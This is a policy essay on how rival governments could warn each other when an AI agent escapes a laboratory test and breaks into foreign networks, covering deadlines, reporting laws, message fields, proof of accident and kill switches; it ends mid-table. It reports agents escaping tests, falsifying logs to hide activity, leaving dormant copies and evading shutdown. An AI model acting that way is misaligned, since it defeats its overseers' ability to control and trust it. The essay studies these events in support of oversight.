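Warning B about everything is the best policy as long as B pays attention, but it becomes the worst once B starts ignoring the warnings. A could avoid choosing between warning about everything and warning selectively by sending the 100 strongest suspicions as urgent warnings and the other 900 in a daily bulletin. B's technicians could then check the bulletin against their own records.

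The costs and probabilities here are invented, and a duty officer could not accurately estimate the real ones in a few minutes. Officials could instead use the rule beforehand to choose triggers that are easy to recognise, such as an agent using a stolen password for a foreign government's network. They would also have to count the harm to both countries, because a government that considers only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

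### How soon should each message arrive?

The bilateral reporting proposal allows 48 hours from the incident. That deadline is too slow for an active agent, and impossible to meet if nobody discovers the incident for two months. A better starting point is when anyone responsible for the AI system has good reason to suspect a qualifying event, even if managers have not confirmed it.

Governments cannot learn everything at the same speed. Gomez and colleagues estimate that responders can judge within hours whether they can halt the harmful process. It may take days or weeks to know whether they have regained control of the system, and weeks or months to know whether they can restore it to its earlier state. Three deadlines would fit this order:

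| Message | Deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 4 hours after the first credible suspicion; at once if the agent may be in a military, warning or emergency system | The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its servers in less than 13 hours |
| Technical update | 24 hours after the alert, then daily until the agent has stopped | OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations within a day of comparing evidence, but OpenAI needed longer to find every version of the model |
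| Final account | 30 days after the agent has stopped, marked provisional if questions remain | Investigators need time to examine records and test their explanation |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. A one-hour limit would give B more time to protect its systems, but A's staff might send an alert before checking whether the suspicious activity was part of an authorised test. A 24-hour limit would give them time to check, but could leave B without a warning until the agent had finished.

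For the first alert, A should assume the worst outcome the evidence allows and lower its estimate later. Gomez and colleagues take this approach to irreversible harm, drawing on work in environmental economics. A can correct an overstatement in its next update, but if it wrongly treats an incident as minor, B may lose the chance to prevent permanent damage.

A should send daily updates even when it has learned nothing new, because B could take an unexplained silence for concealment. The final account should also be open to revision. If a related incident occurs within 90 days, the longest period in Gomez and colleagues' test for patterns, the two governments should examine both cases together.

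### Would the Medicare breach have qualified?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent also wrote files onto an internal server. The proposed rules differ on whether such a breach calls for a warning.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
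|---|---|---|
| Eight-criterion framework, breach assessed alone | Alert or discard | The harm was limited; the result depends on whether assessors think the agent came close to causing severe harm |
| Eight-criterion framework, breach grouped with the Hugging Face intrusion | Probably escalate | Both happened within 30 days, and together they affected organisations in two countries |
| Elmgren and Koh's definition | Not an incident | The breach did not require an urgent large-scale response |
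| Bilateral reporting proposal | Probably no report | No deaths or injuries, and the portal is hard to class as critical infrastructure; the cost of the investigation might still exceed $200,000 |
| Gruetzemacher's scheme | Outside it | Regaining control was neither extremely costly nor impossible |
| American proposal, as Tom's Hardware describes it | Notify | A government could mistake the intrusion for an attack |

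The eight-criterion framework gives different results depending on who has the records. Australia knew about one breach at most, but OpenAI could have connected the two breaches by 12 August. If the company had treated them as a pattern, it would have had grounds for an international warning four weeks before it wrote to Australia.

The larger disagreement is over whether a warning should depend on the damage an act does or, as in the American proposal, on how the act may look. A rule based on damage treats the breach as minor, as Australia's deputy prime minister did. But unknown files on a government server could be the start of a much larger attack, and a rival that found them during a standoff would have to consider that before it knew how little the agent had done.

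A crisis protocol should therefore require a first alert whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another government's systems, or to a network that its emergency services rely on, even if the agent does no damage. Under this rule and the four-hour deadline, Australia would have received an alert by 12 August. Officials could have closed the case in the next day's update if the evidence showed that the agent had stopped and done no lasting harm.

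## Who should send the warning, and what should it say?

A four-hour deadline for warnings between governments does little good if the laboratory takes two weeks to tell its own government. In the hospital case, the warning has to pass from the laboratory in A to an office of A's government, then to B's contact point, and then to the people who run B's hospitals and warships. Existing law deals mainly with the first step, the laboratory's report to its own authorities, and usually allows days for it.

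### What must a laboratory tell its own government?

The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| | What a company must report | Deadline | In force? | Does it cover tests of unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Yes | Disputed |
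| California | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if such an incident puts lives at imminent risk | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Nearly the same incidents as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the developer trains or runs the model in the state |
| China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of seriousness | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other network operators | Yes | Unclear |

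The AI Act duties behind the European code begin when a developer puts a model on the market, but OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act also exempts "research, testing and development" of models before they reach the market, though not testing in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The code goes further than the Act because its reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but a company that has not signed could still try to rely on the exemption.

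Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion. It also filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, although nobody has shown measurable harm there. TNW points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour that causes no concrete harm.

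California's law, SB 53, clearly covers unreleased models, but few incidents qualify. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

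The 24-hour rule has the same gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose the laboratory in the hospital case were in California and saw its agent disable the hospital's servers. Unless the agent had also deceived the laboratory, SB 53 would impose no clear duty to notify anyone until a patient was harmed.

New York keeps nearly the same list of incidents but makes it harder to delay reporting them. The 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company therefore can't gain time by leaving its investigation open.

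OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

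A lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave most incidents unreported to the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

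In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The Chinese deadlines in the table come from broader rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025. They are by far the shortest of the four, but they apply mainly to the operator of the damaged network, so a Chinese laboratory might not have to report what its agent did to someone else's network. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exclude models still in development.

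None of these laws would get a warning to B. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the federal government, but it does not have to, and it must first weigh risks to trade secrets and national security. SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. The laboratory could comply fully with the law and B's hospitals could still receive no warning. A crisis protocol would need its own domestic rule requiring a laboratory to telephone a national AI incident desk as soon as an event may call for a warning to another state, regardless of any other reports it must make.

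Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but would set up the channel now, because a mature reporting system may take too long to develop. Setting up the channel first seems better, since even without a reporting law, B could use it to ask A about an intrusion that B had found itself. But until the companies have to report, the channel will carry few warnings about intrusions that the victim has not noticed.

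### Which office should contact the other government?

In their September 2026 statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States and China announced a channel but did not say which agencies will run it. Elmgren and Koh suggest, as one option, that the US State Department lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* examines the strengths and limits of all four agencies.

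| Office | What it would bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | It runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link to Moscow | Technical expertise in advanced models |
| CAISI | The largest pool of model-testing expertise in the US government, and agreements with the leading laboratories | Power to order a company to do anything |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | It represents China in AI talks and is the State Department's usual counterpart | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other agencies |
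| CAC | Authority over AI services, technical partners and a short route to the top leadership | A purely technical role, since it also controls online information |

Each pair combines diplomats who can speak for the government with technicians who can understand the message. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting CAC lead, so that a warning reaches technical experts immediately. Sending every message to both Chinese offices and both American offices at the same time would be simpler. A protocol should not depend on one ministry to forward a warning, as Norway's rocket notice did in 1995.

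CAISI's position is fragile. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. According to Asia Society, CAISI's assessments of Chinese models also make it politically awkward as a formal counterpart for Beijing. CAISI could still supply engineers to a desk that the State Department runs, but the desk would need staff and money that remain in place when the director changes.

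*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would instead rely on the American AI safety institute (CAISI's predecessor) and the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Chinese association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, and does not itself test models. It could help choose experts, but it would be poorly suited to handling emergency communications.

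The desks also need agreed procedures. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with a coordinating group led by appointed representatives from each side. Subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives, and military and civilian cybersecurity officials. The dialogue would define terms, exchange routine information, draw up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Scheduled meetings suit this work because duty officers should not have to negotiate the meaning of a term like "contained" during an incident.

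### Civilian or military?

Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts, but a purely civilian desk would be weak in the hospital case, because B's admirals need the warning as much as its technicians do. The technicians need it to protect patients, and the admirals need it because they may be about to treat the intrusion as the start of a war. China's armed forces also have their own groups that follow commercial AI and send assessments up the chain of command, according to Asia Society. Chinese commanders could therefore form a view of an incident before a message to the Foreign Ministry reached them.

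The American risk reduction centre offers a compromise. Its director is a State Department official, and its deputy director is a senior military officer on active duty, traditionally from the Air Force. Elmgren and Koh use this model for a possible AI centre but would take the deputy from CAISI. The centre would then lack the person best placed to call a fleet commander during a standoff. A civilian desk with a military officer on every shift would keep the channel under civilian control and still reach the armed forces within minutes. Melanie Sisson told VOA that communication about an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders, so the desk would also need a direct line to their offices.

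### Who knows, and who may speak?

In the hospital case, the "expertise-authority gap" that Xiao describes is between the laboratory's engineers and A's ministers. An engineer can read the agent's records and may be able to stop it, but cannot promise B that A's navy isn't about to attack. A's foreign minister can make that promise but doesn't know whether the agent is still running.

Asia Society finds a similar gap inside each government. CAISI can test models but cannot regulate them, while American security agencies have more power but less experience of how models behave. In China, several ministries have some authority over AI, but none specialises in judging the risks of the most advanced models. Moving experts from companies into government would solve only part of the problem, since they might still work for an agency whose advice nobody has to follow.

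Xiao recommends more systematic channels between policymakers and technical experts. Two arrangements would matter most for a crisis protocol. First, each large laboratory would keep an engineer on call who could stop any test without asking a manager and who had the national desk's number. Second, the desk's duty officer would have standing permission to send a first alert containing only facts in agreed fields. Ministers would still decide on anything further, such as an apology, an offer of compensation or a statement about the fleet.

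Permission to stop a test matters because the test can keep running after a problem is detected. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened.

Letting a duty officer write to a rival without a minister's approval avoids a delay that could easily use up the four hours. Some officials will dislike this, and a careless sentence could sound like a confession or a threat, but fixed fields in the message reduce that risk.

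### A first message for the hospital case

A warning could reuse parts of existing incident forms. The EU's reporting template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate entries for when an incident happened, when someone detected it, and when the manufacturer realised that it had to report. It also distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports. Under the bilateral reporting proposal, a report would cover the nature of the failure, whether it is contained, its impact and the follow-up measures. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on several public classifications of AI incidents, including the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which is meant to help policymakers understand incidents and identify risky systems.

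Forms like these are for regulators, who don't have to act immediately. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't cover whether the agent is still active or whom to call, which would be among B's first questions in the hospital case.

The message below assumes that B is eight hours ahead of Universal Time (UTC), so the agent's first login, at 4:10 a.m. in B, was at 20:10 UTC the previous day.

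| Field | What A writes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | First alert, number 1. Real event, not an exercise. Sent 23:40 UTC, 6 May. | Numbering reveals a missing message. A shared clock avoids confusion over dates, which differed between Australia and the United States in the Medicare case. |
| Known | An AI agent got out of a test at a private laboratory in A. The laboratory's records show that it logged in to a hospital network in B from 20:10 UTC. | A states only what the records show and does not yet explain why it happened. |
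| Suspected | The agent may have disabled servers there. It may have entered other networks. | A can later withdraw a suspicion without casting doubt on the facts. |
| Systems affected | Probably patient records and laboratory results. We have found no access to military or warning systems, but we are still checking. | B's admirals will look for this line first. |
| Role of government | This office knows of no government order for this activity. It is asking the armed forces and intelligence services. | A duty officer cannot know every secret operation, so a flat denial could turn out to be false. |
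| Still active? | Unknown. The laboratory stopped one copy at 22:50 UTC and is looking for others. | OpenAI found another version of its research model after staff had reported that everything was shut down. |
| Steps taken | The laboratory has ended the test, cut its outside connections and is preserving all records. | B learns what A has already done and that the evidence should survive. |
| Technical indicators | We attach three internet addresses and one account name. Please block the addresses, disable the account and keep your logs. | B's technicians can act on this even if B's leaders doubt the rest. |
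| Confidence | The agent came from this laboratory: above 90%. It caused all the damage: about 60%. | A may be sure of the source and unsure of the effects, so each claim has its own figure. |
| Next update | By 03:40 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new. | B can tell a routine wait from a broken promise. |
| Contact | A's AI incident desk, on the number you already hold. A laboratory engineer can join the call. Please confirm receipt. | A forger could put a false number in the message, so B uses the one on file. |

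The laboratory can supply most of the technical entries within an hour or so, but only the government can fill in the entry on its own role. If the laboratory's information is ready first, A should send the message with that entry marked "unknown" and fill it in when it sends the update.

The confidence figures should reflect how reliable the records are, as well as what they contain. According to VOA, Reuters reported that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the agent in A could have changed the laboratory's records, A should lower its figures and tell B why.

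B could use the same form if it discovered the intrusion first. It would fill in the affected systems and the indicators, mark most other fields "unknown", and ask A to find whoever controls the addresses.

### Getting the message through

B has to know that the message came from A's desk, and the usual method is a digital signature. A's desk signs the message with a secret key, and B checks the signature with a matching public key that the two sides exchanged in person beforehand. A forger without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. The desk should keep that key on a machine not connected to its ordinary network, since an agent that steals passwords might steal keys too. B's officer should then call back on the number on file and read out the message number. The officer should not rely on recognising a voice, because AI can imitate one. Once these checks establish who sent the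 warning, B still has to decide whether to believe it.

Even the name of the subject could cause trouble in translation. In September the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government's English text called them "AI incidents". An officer who knew only the usual meaning of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might think the American channel excluded ordinary agents. The two sides should agree on a short glossary in both languages, covering words such as "intrusion", "attack", "contained" and "loss of control". They could use codes for the most urgent fields, such as yes, no or unknown for "still active". Each side would write the rest in its own language and attach a rough translation, but the original would be authoritative.

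Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Staffing one position for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or 5.25 if leave, illness and training take up a fifth of their time. A desk with a technician, a diplomat who speaks the other side's language and a military officer on every shift would therefore need about 16 people.

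Drills should start at the laboratory, because testing only the line between the capitals would miss most of the places where the warning could be held up. The hospital warning has at least four handovers: from the engineer to the laboratory's duty manager, from the laboratory to A's desk, from A's desk to B's, and from B's desk to the hospitals and the navy. If each handover works on time in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the whole chain works on time in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). The two governments should also practise with incomplete messages, corrections and a warning that turns out to be false. They should clearly label every drill message and, during a real standoff, limit drills to simple line tests.

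### Would the message give away secrets?

Governments and companies may object that such a message shows a rival what their models can do and where their defences are weak. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A first alert can leave out a good deal without becoming useless:

- the name of the model, its size and how the laboratory trained it;
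- its scores in tests of hacking ability;
- the task and instructions that the agent was working on;
- the weakness that let it out of the test environment;
- the methods that the laboratory used to detect it;
- the name of the laboratory, as long as A's desk can reach its engineers.

The bilateral reporting proposal would include a model card, a developer's public description of a model. Sharing the card for a released product gives little away, but an unreleased research model may have no card, and writing one for a rival would reveal much more than B needs to protect a hospital. Test scores are sensitive too. According to Asia Society, the United States plans to classify the benchmark it uses to identify models with advanced hacking abilities because of concern that published thresholds could reveal information about cyber operations.

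B already has most of the information in the alert. Its servers recorded the addresses and the account name, and it knows from the damage that the agent could get in. B learns from the alert which of its log entries matter. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face published far more than this, including the two flaws in its software that the agents had exploited. B can protect its own secrets by replying only that it has received the alert and that the indicators match.

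When A leaves information out of the warning, it should mark it "withheld" rather than "unknown". SB 53 has a similar rule for the safety documents that companies must publish. A company may remove trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as that is safe, and keep the full version for five years. If A did the same, B would not discover months later that A had known something it had called unknown.

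The conflict is harder to avoid when the agent got in through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. B needs to fix the flaw, but A's intelligence services may want to keep using it against other targets. The US National Security Agency, for example, has both offensive and defensive cyber missions. A could tell B which program to disconnect without explaining the flaw, though a skilled team would then know where to look. If the desk had to ask the intelligence services before sending even the program's name, the services would have a reason to delay. The protocol should let the desk send the name without asking them whenever lives are at risk.

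Leaving out details would help least if the agent belonged to A's own intelligence service. The addresses alone could expose an operation that A wants to deny, and B would probably guess why A had marked its government's role "withheld". A would have to decide whether helping the hospital was worth losing the operation.

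## What should both sides do until the cause is known?

Within minutes, B can confirm that a warning came from A's desk, but it can't confirm that the warning is true. If A's intelligence service had attacked the hospitals on purpose, A could send the same message, blame a private laboratory and ask B to stay calm. B therefore has to judge A mainly by what A does after sending the warning.

### Why A's word is not enough

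Suppose B thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Out of 200 such cases, B would expect 100 accidents and 100 attacks. If every sender claims an accident, B receives the claim in all 200 cases, so the chance of an accident stays at 50%.

Halting the system and opening its logs would hurt an attacker more than a state whose system malfunctioned. Suppose A would take both steps in 90% of accidents and 10% of attacks. Out of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, B would see A take them in 90 accidents and 10 attacks, so if A does, the chance of an accident rises from 50% to 90%. If A refuses, the remaining cases are 10 accidents and 90 attacks, so the chance falls to 10%.

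The result also depends on the starting odds. A proof multiplies the odds of an accident by *h*/*a*, where *h* is the share of honest senders who would provide it and *a* is the share of attackers who would. Here the multiplier is 9. In the earlier example, where stray agents cause a fifth of intrusions and B has found traces typical of a state, the odds of an accident are 1 to 8. The same proof raises them to 9 to 8, a chance of about 53%. A second, equally strong proof would raise the chance to about 91% if it is independent of the first. Two sets of records from the same laboratory computer are not independent, because one forger could alter both.

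An honest government may also keep its logs closed to protect its secrets. If only 30% of honest senders would open their logs, opening them raises B's estimate of the chance that it was an accident from 50% to just 75%, and refusing lowers it only to 44%. If two governments promised in advance to open their logs after an accident, more honest senders would open them, and B could learn more from either response. All these percentages are invented, and in a crisis B's officials could only guess at the real ones.

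Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a related problem: how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They treat private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", since anyone can give them at no cost. They then compare four kinds of cost that could make a promise more believable. In the hospital case, these might be:

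- Tying hands: A's president publicly promises to release the records and would lose face by breaking the promise.
- Sunk costs: A pays the hospitals immediately, whatever happens later.
- Installment costs: A commits itself to paying for years of extra monitoring.
- Reducible costs: A deposits money and gets it back only if it keeps its word.

Patell and Guest find sunk and installment costs poorly suited to their problem, because an aggressive state gains even more from being believed than a restrained one does and would accept those costs too. Similarly, an attacker planning to move its fleet in the morning might pay $50 million for six quiet hours. A halt is more convincing if it requires the attacker to give up access that it still needs.

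A government's other activities can make its claims harder to believe. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a US presidential memorandum of August 2026 set up a programme for approved private companies to carry out federally controlled cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. A rival may therefore be slower to believe the next American company that says its agent escaped from a test, and Washington would have to offer stronger proof that it was an accident.

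### Six kinds of proof

| What A does | What B learns | How an attacker could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Halts the system | Whether the activity in B's networks stops | Stop one copy and keep another in reserve, or halt only after the damage is done |
| Sends technical indicators | Which log entries belong to the agent | Send only what B has already found and keep a second way in |
| Preserves and opens its logs | What people told the agent to do, and what it did | Delete entries, or stage an innocent-looking test with a deliberate way out |
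| Admits an outside examiner | Whether someone else reads the records in the same way | Pick a friendly examiner or restrict what it may see |
| Helps with repair | How the agent got in and what it changed | Use the repair work to explore B's networks |
| Pays compensation | That A is willing to bear some of the cost | Treat the money as the price of the attack |

B can observe part of a halt for itself. If A announces that it will stop the agent at 00:30 and the activity in the hospital network ends then, A has shown that it controls the agent. This doesn't show that the intrusion was an accident, since a deliberate attacker would have the same control. Stopping does set back an attacker that wanted to keep spying or spreading, but one that aimed to disable the hospitals before a battle has already done so and loses nothing by stopping.

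Continued activity does not prove bad faith either. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system working against its operators might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again later. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that someone trying to switch off a widely distributed AI would first have to find all of it. A should list the copies it has stopped and say where it is still looking, so B does not mistake an incomplete search for a lie.

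Technical indicators are most convincing when they lead B to something it had missed. If A discloses a stolen account that B had not noticed, B can close it, so an attacker who disclosed it would lose that access. Indicators that B already has still help match the two investigations, but an attacker can send them without giving anything up.

A's logs are the best evidence of intent because they can include the instructions that people gave the agent. To let B detect later tampering, A can run the whole file through a one-way function and send B the resulting string with the first alert. If anyone changes the file afterwards, its string will no longer match. The method cannot detect entries that someone falsified before A made the string, so A has to make it early. Just Security recommends tamper-proof logging for any AI systems used in the new American programme. Even perfect logs might not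 show whether someone left the test environment open on purpose, so investigators would also need the staff's messages and the history of the environment's settings.

A company may be reluctant to hand over such detailed records. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' traces, the detailed record of their actions. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them when eWeek published *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, which notes that live passwords and details of exploitable flaws could be removed first. OpenAI's own report, published in August, contained almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, unlike METR's. Mowshowitz (2026) complains about this in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. A passage in which the agent explains why it wants the hospital's password could be more useful to B than pages of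 A's summary.

An outside examiner can read sensitive records without giving them to B. OpenAI (2026) says it engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done on its own network and on Hugging Face's. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, on an assessment of the models' behaviour. The two organisations planned to publish the terms and scope of their engagement. Publishing these details is good practice, because an examiner who has seen only part of the evidence may honestly report finding nothing. Forlini (2026) reports that the company's account and the independent assessment came out on the same day.

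OpenAI chose these examiners itself, which a rival government would not accept. A and B could each list several experts in peacetime and let the other side strike out names. After an incident, one expert from each side and a third from a country that both accept would work on A's premises. They would report their findings to B but leave the raw records in A. Agreeing on the lists would take time because many of the people who can read an advanced agent's logs work for companies or institutes in the rival countries.

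Help with repair can be valuable even if it proves little. The Record reports that after the July intrusion, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its most advanced models without the usual safety filters. Similar filters had hampered Hugging Face's own investigation. B would be unwise to let A's engineers or models into its hospital networks during a standoff. A could instead send written repair instructions for B's technicians to test on a spare server, or pay for a contractor that B chooses.

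Hugging Face also asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to support cyber defence across its community. Such compensation eases the harm but is weak evidence of an accident, because it costs an attacker as much as an honest sender. Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where a neutral party holds the money. A and B might each deposit $200 million before any incident. If examiners found an intrusion accidental, the neutral party would pay the victim's losses from A's deposit and leave A the rest. If they found it deliberate, B would get all of A's deposit. An attacker would then expect to lose much more than an honest sender. Patell and Guest concede that such arrangements are unfamiliar and that no deposit may be large enough when the possible gains are enormous. The gains from one hospital intrusion are smaller than those in their scenario, but a state preparing for war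 could still write off the money.

### Who can stop a private company's system at 3 a.m.?

A can offer a halt as proof only if someone in A has the power to order it. Unlike the stray nuclear weapons in the 1971 agreement, the agent does not belong to A's government. The laboratory's duty engineer should normally be able to stop the agent, but the government needs its own authority to order a halt in case the engineer cannot be reached or the company refuses.

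The US government has already made a company switch off AI models within hours. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening. The government was worried about a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed how serious it was. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, concludes that the order most likely relied on export control law and calls for a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

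The episode shows that a government can act quickly on a Friday evening, but the same order might not have stopped the agent in the hospital case. The order restricted who could use the models, not what the models did, so an American engineer could have continued an internal test. It is also not known to have included any instruction to preserve evidence.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, fits the problem better. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of its operation), warn affected users and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The company could appeal within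 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

The required check would make A's assurances more useful to B. An official could tell B that inspectors had confirmed the shutdown, rather than passing on a company's unverified claim, as the White House apparently did in October.

However, the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agent in the hospital case was in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent left the controlled environment, but the laboratory's lawyers might dispute this while patients waited. The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others. A crisis protocol would need domestic rules that also cover small laboratories and unreleased models.

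California's government proposed a similar power in November. State officials could order an immediate halt if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to act, and that large developers would have to show they can shut their models down. Neither the state proposal nor the federal bill had become law by 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

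China could apply its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding to contain the emergency and limit the harm, and rebuilding and learning from what happened. A national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI services in guidelines issued in September 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests measures for each phase. In the response phase, a developer would suspend or restrict both public and internal access to a dangerous model, and cloud companies could cut off the computers an escaped system was using. Restricting internal access matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal tests.

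American cybersecurity guidance, which Gruetzemacher summarises, follows a similar order: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Duty officers in the two countries could therefore share a checklist without either country adopting the other's system.

Both countries would still have to decide when an ordinary company problem becomes an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold for this. It recommends written escalation procedures, regular exercises, and rapid, flexible containment measures. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

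For the hospital case, A's incident desk would need an official on every shift who can order a temporary halt without waiting for a minister. The order could expire after 24 hours unless a more senior official renews it. The first step should be to cut the agent's outside connections and save a copy of its memory and logs, since switching off a machine can destroy evidence. If the company did not answer, the desk would call the cloud provider. Halting one test would also do less harm than shutting down a whole model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that sudden shutdowns could disrupt the many businesses that have built AI into their work. A's own hospitals might also be affected.

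### What should B do, and what should it hold back?

B can protect itself without trusting A. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials, tightened the controls on its servers, improved its alerts and hired forensic specialists. None of these steps would have harmed an innocent party. B can take the same steps. It can also move patients, disconnect hospitals from the internet, and search its ports and military networks for the same traces.

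B should hold back anything that would harm A or be hard to reverse:

- attacks on A's forces or territory;
- intrusions into A's computers, including an attempt to shut down the agent inside the laboratory;
- sanctions, and a public accusation against A's government.

Entering the laboratory's network without A's consent might let B save the hospitals sooner than waiting for A. But A would see an intrusion from a country whose warships face its own, and could mistake this for an attack. The intrusion would also raise the legal questions about countermeasures. If A cannot stop the agent, B could ask for permission to stop it, or help A's technicians do so.

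B's navy may have to prepare in case the intrusion is the start of an attack. It can move ships apart and put more crews on duty, but should avoid aiming weapons or approaching A's ships. B should tell A that these steps are defensive, as the United States told Moscow about its alert on 11 September 2001.

People should approve any response that could harm the other side. For accidents, Gruetzemacher uses automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset, and for AI systems that work against human control, he uses escalating measures that someone must deliberately authorise. B does not yet know which kind of event it faces, so it could divide its measures by their effects instead. Software may automatically block an address or isolate a server, because B can undo that in minutes, but it should not break into a foreign network or fire a weapon on its own. The person deciding should see A's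 original message and the evidence on both sides, not only an AI system's recommendation.

### How long should restraint last?

Because an attacker could easily exploit a fixed pause, B could promise restraint in short stages, each depending on what A has done:

| Time since A's first alert | What A must have done | What B does |
|---|---|---|
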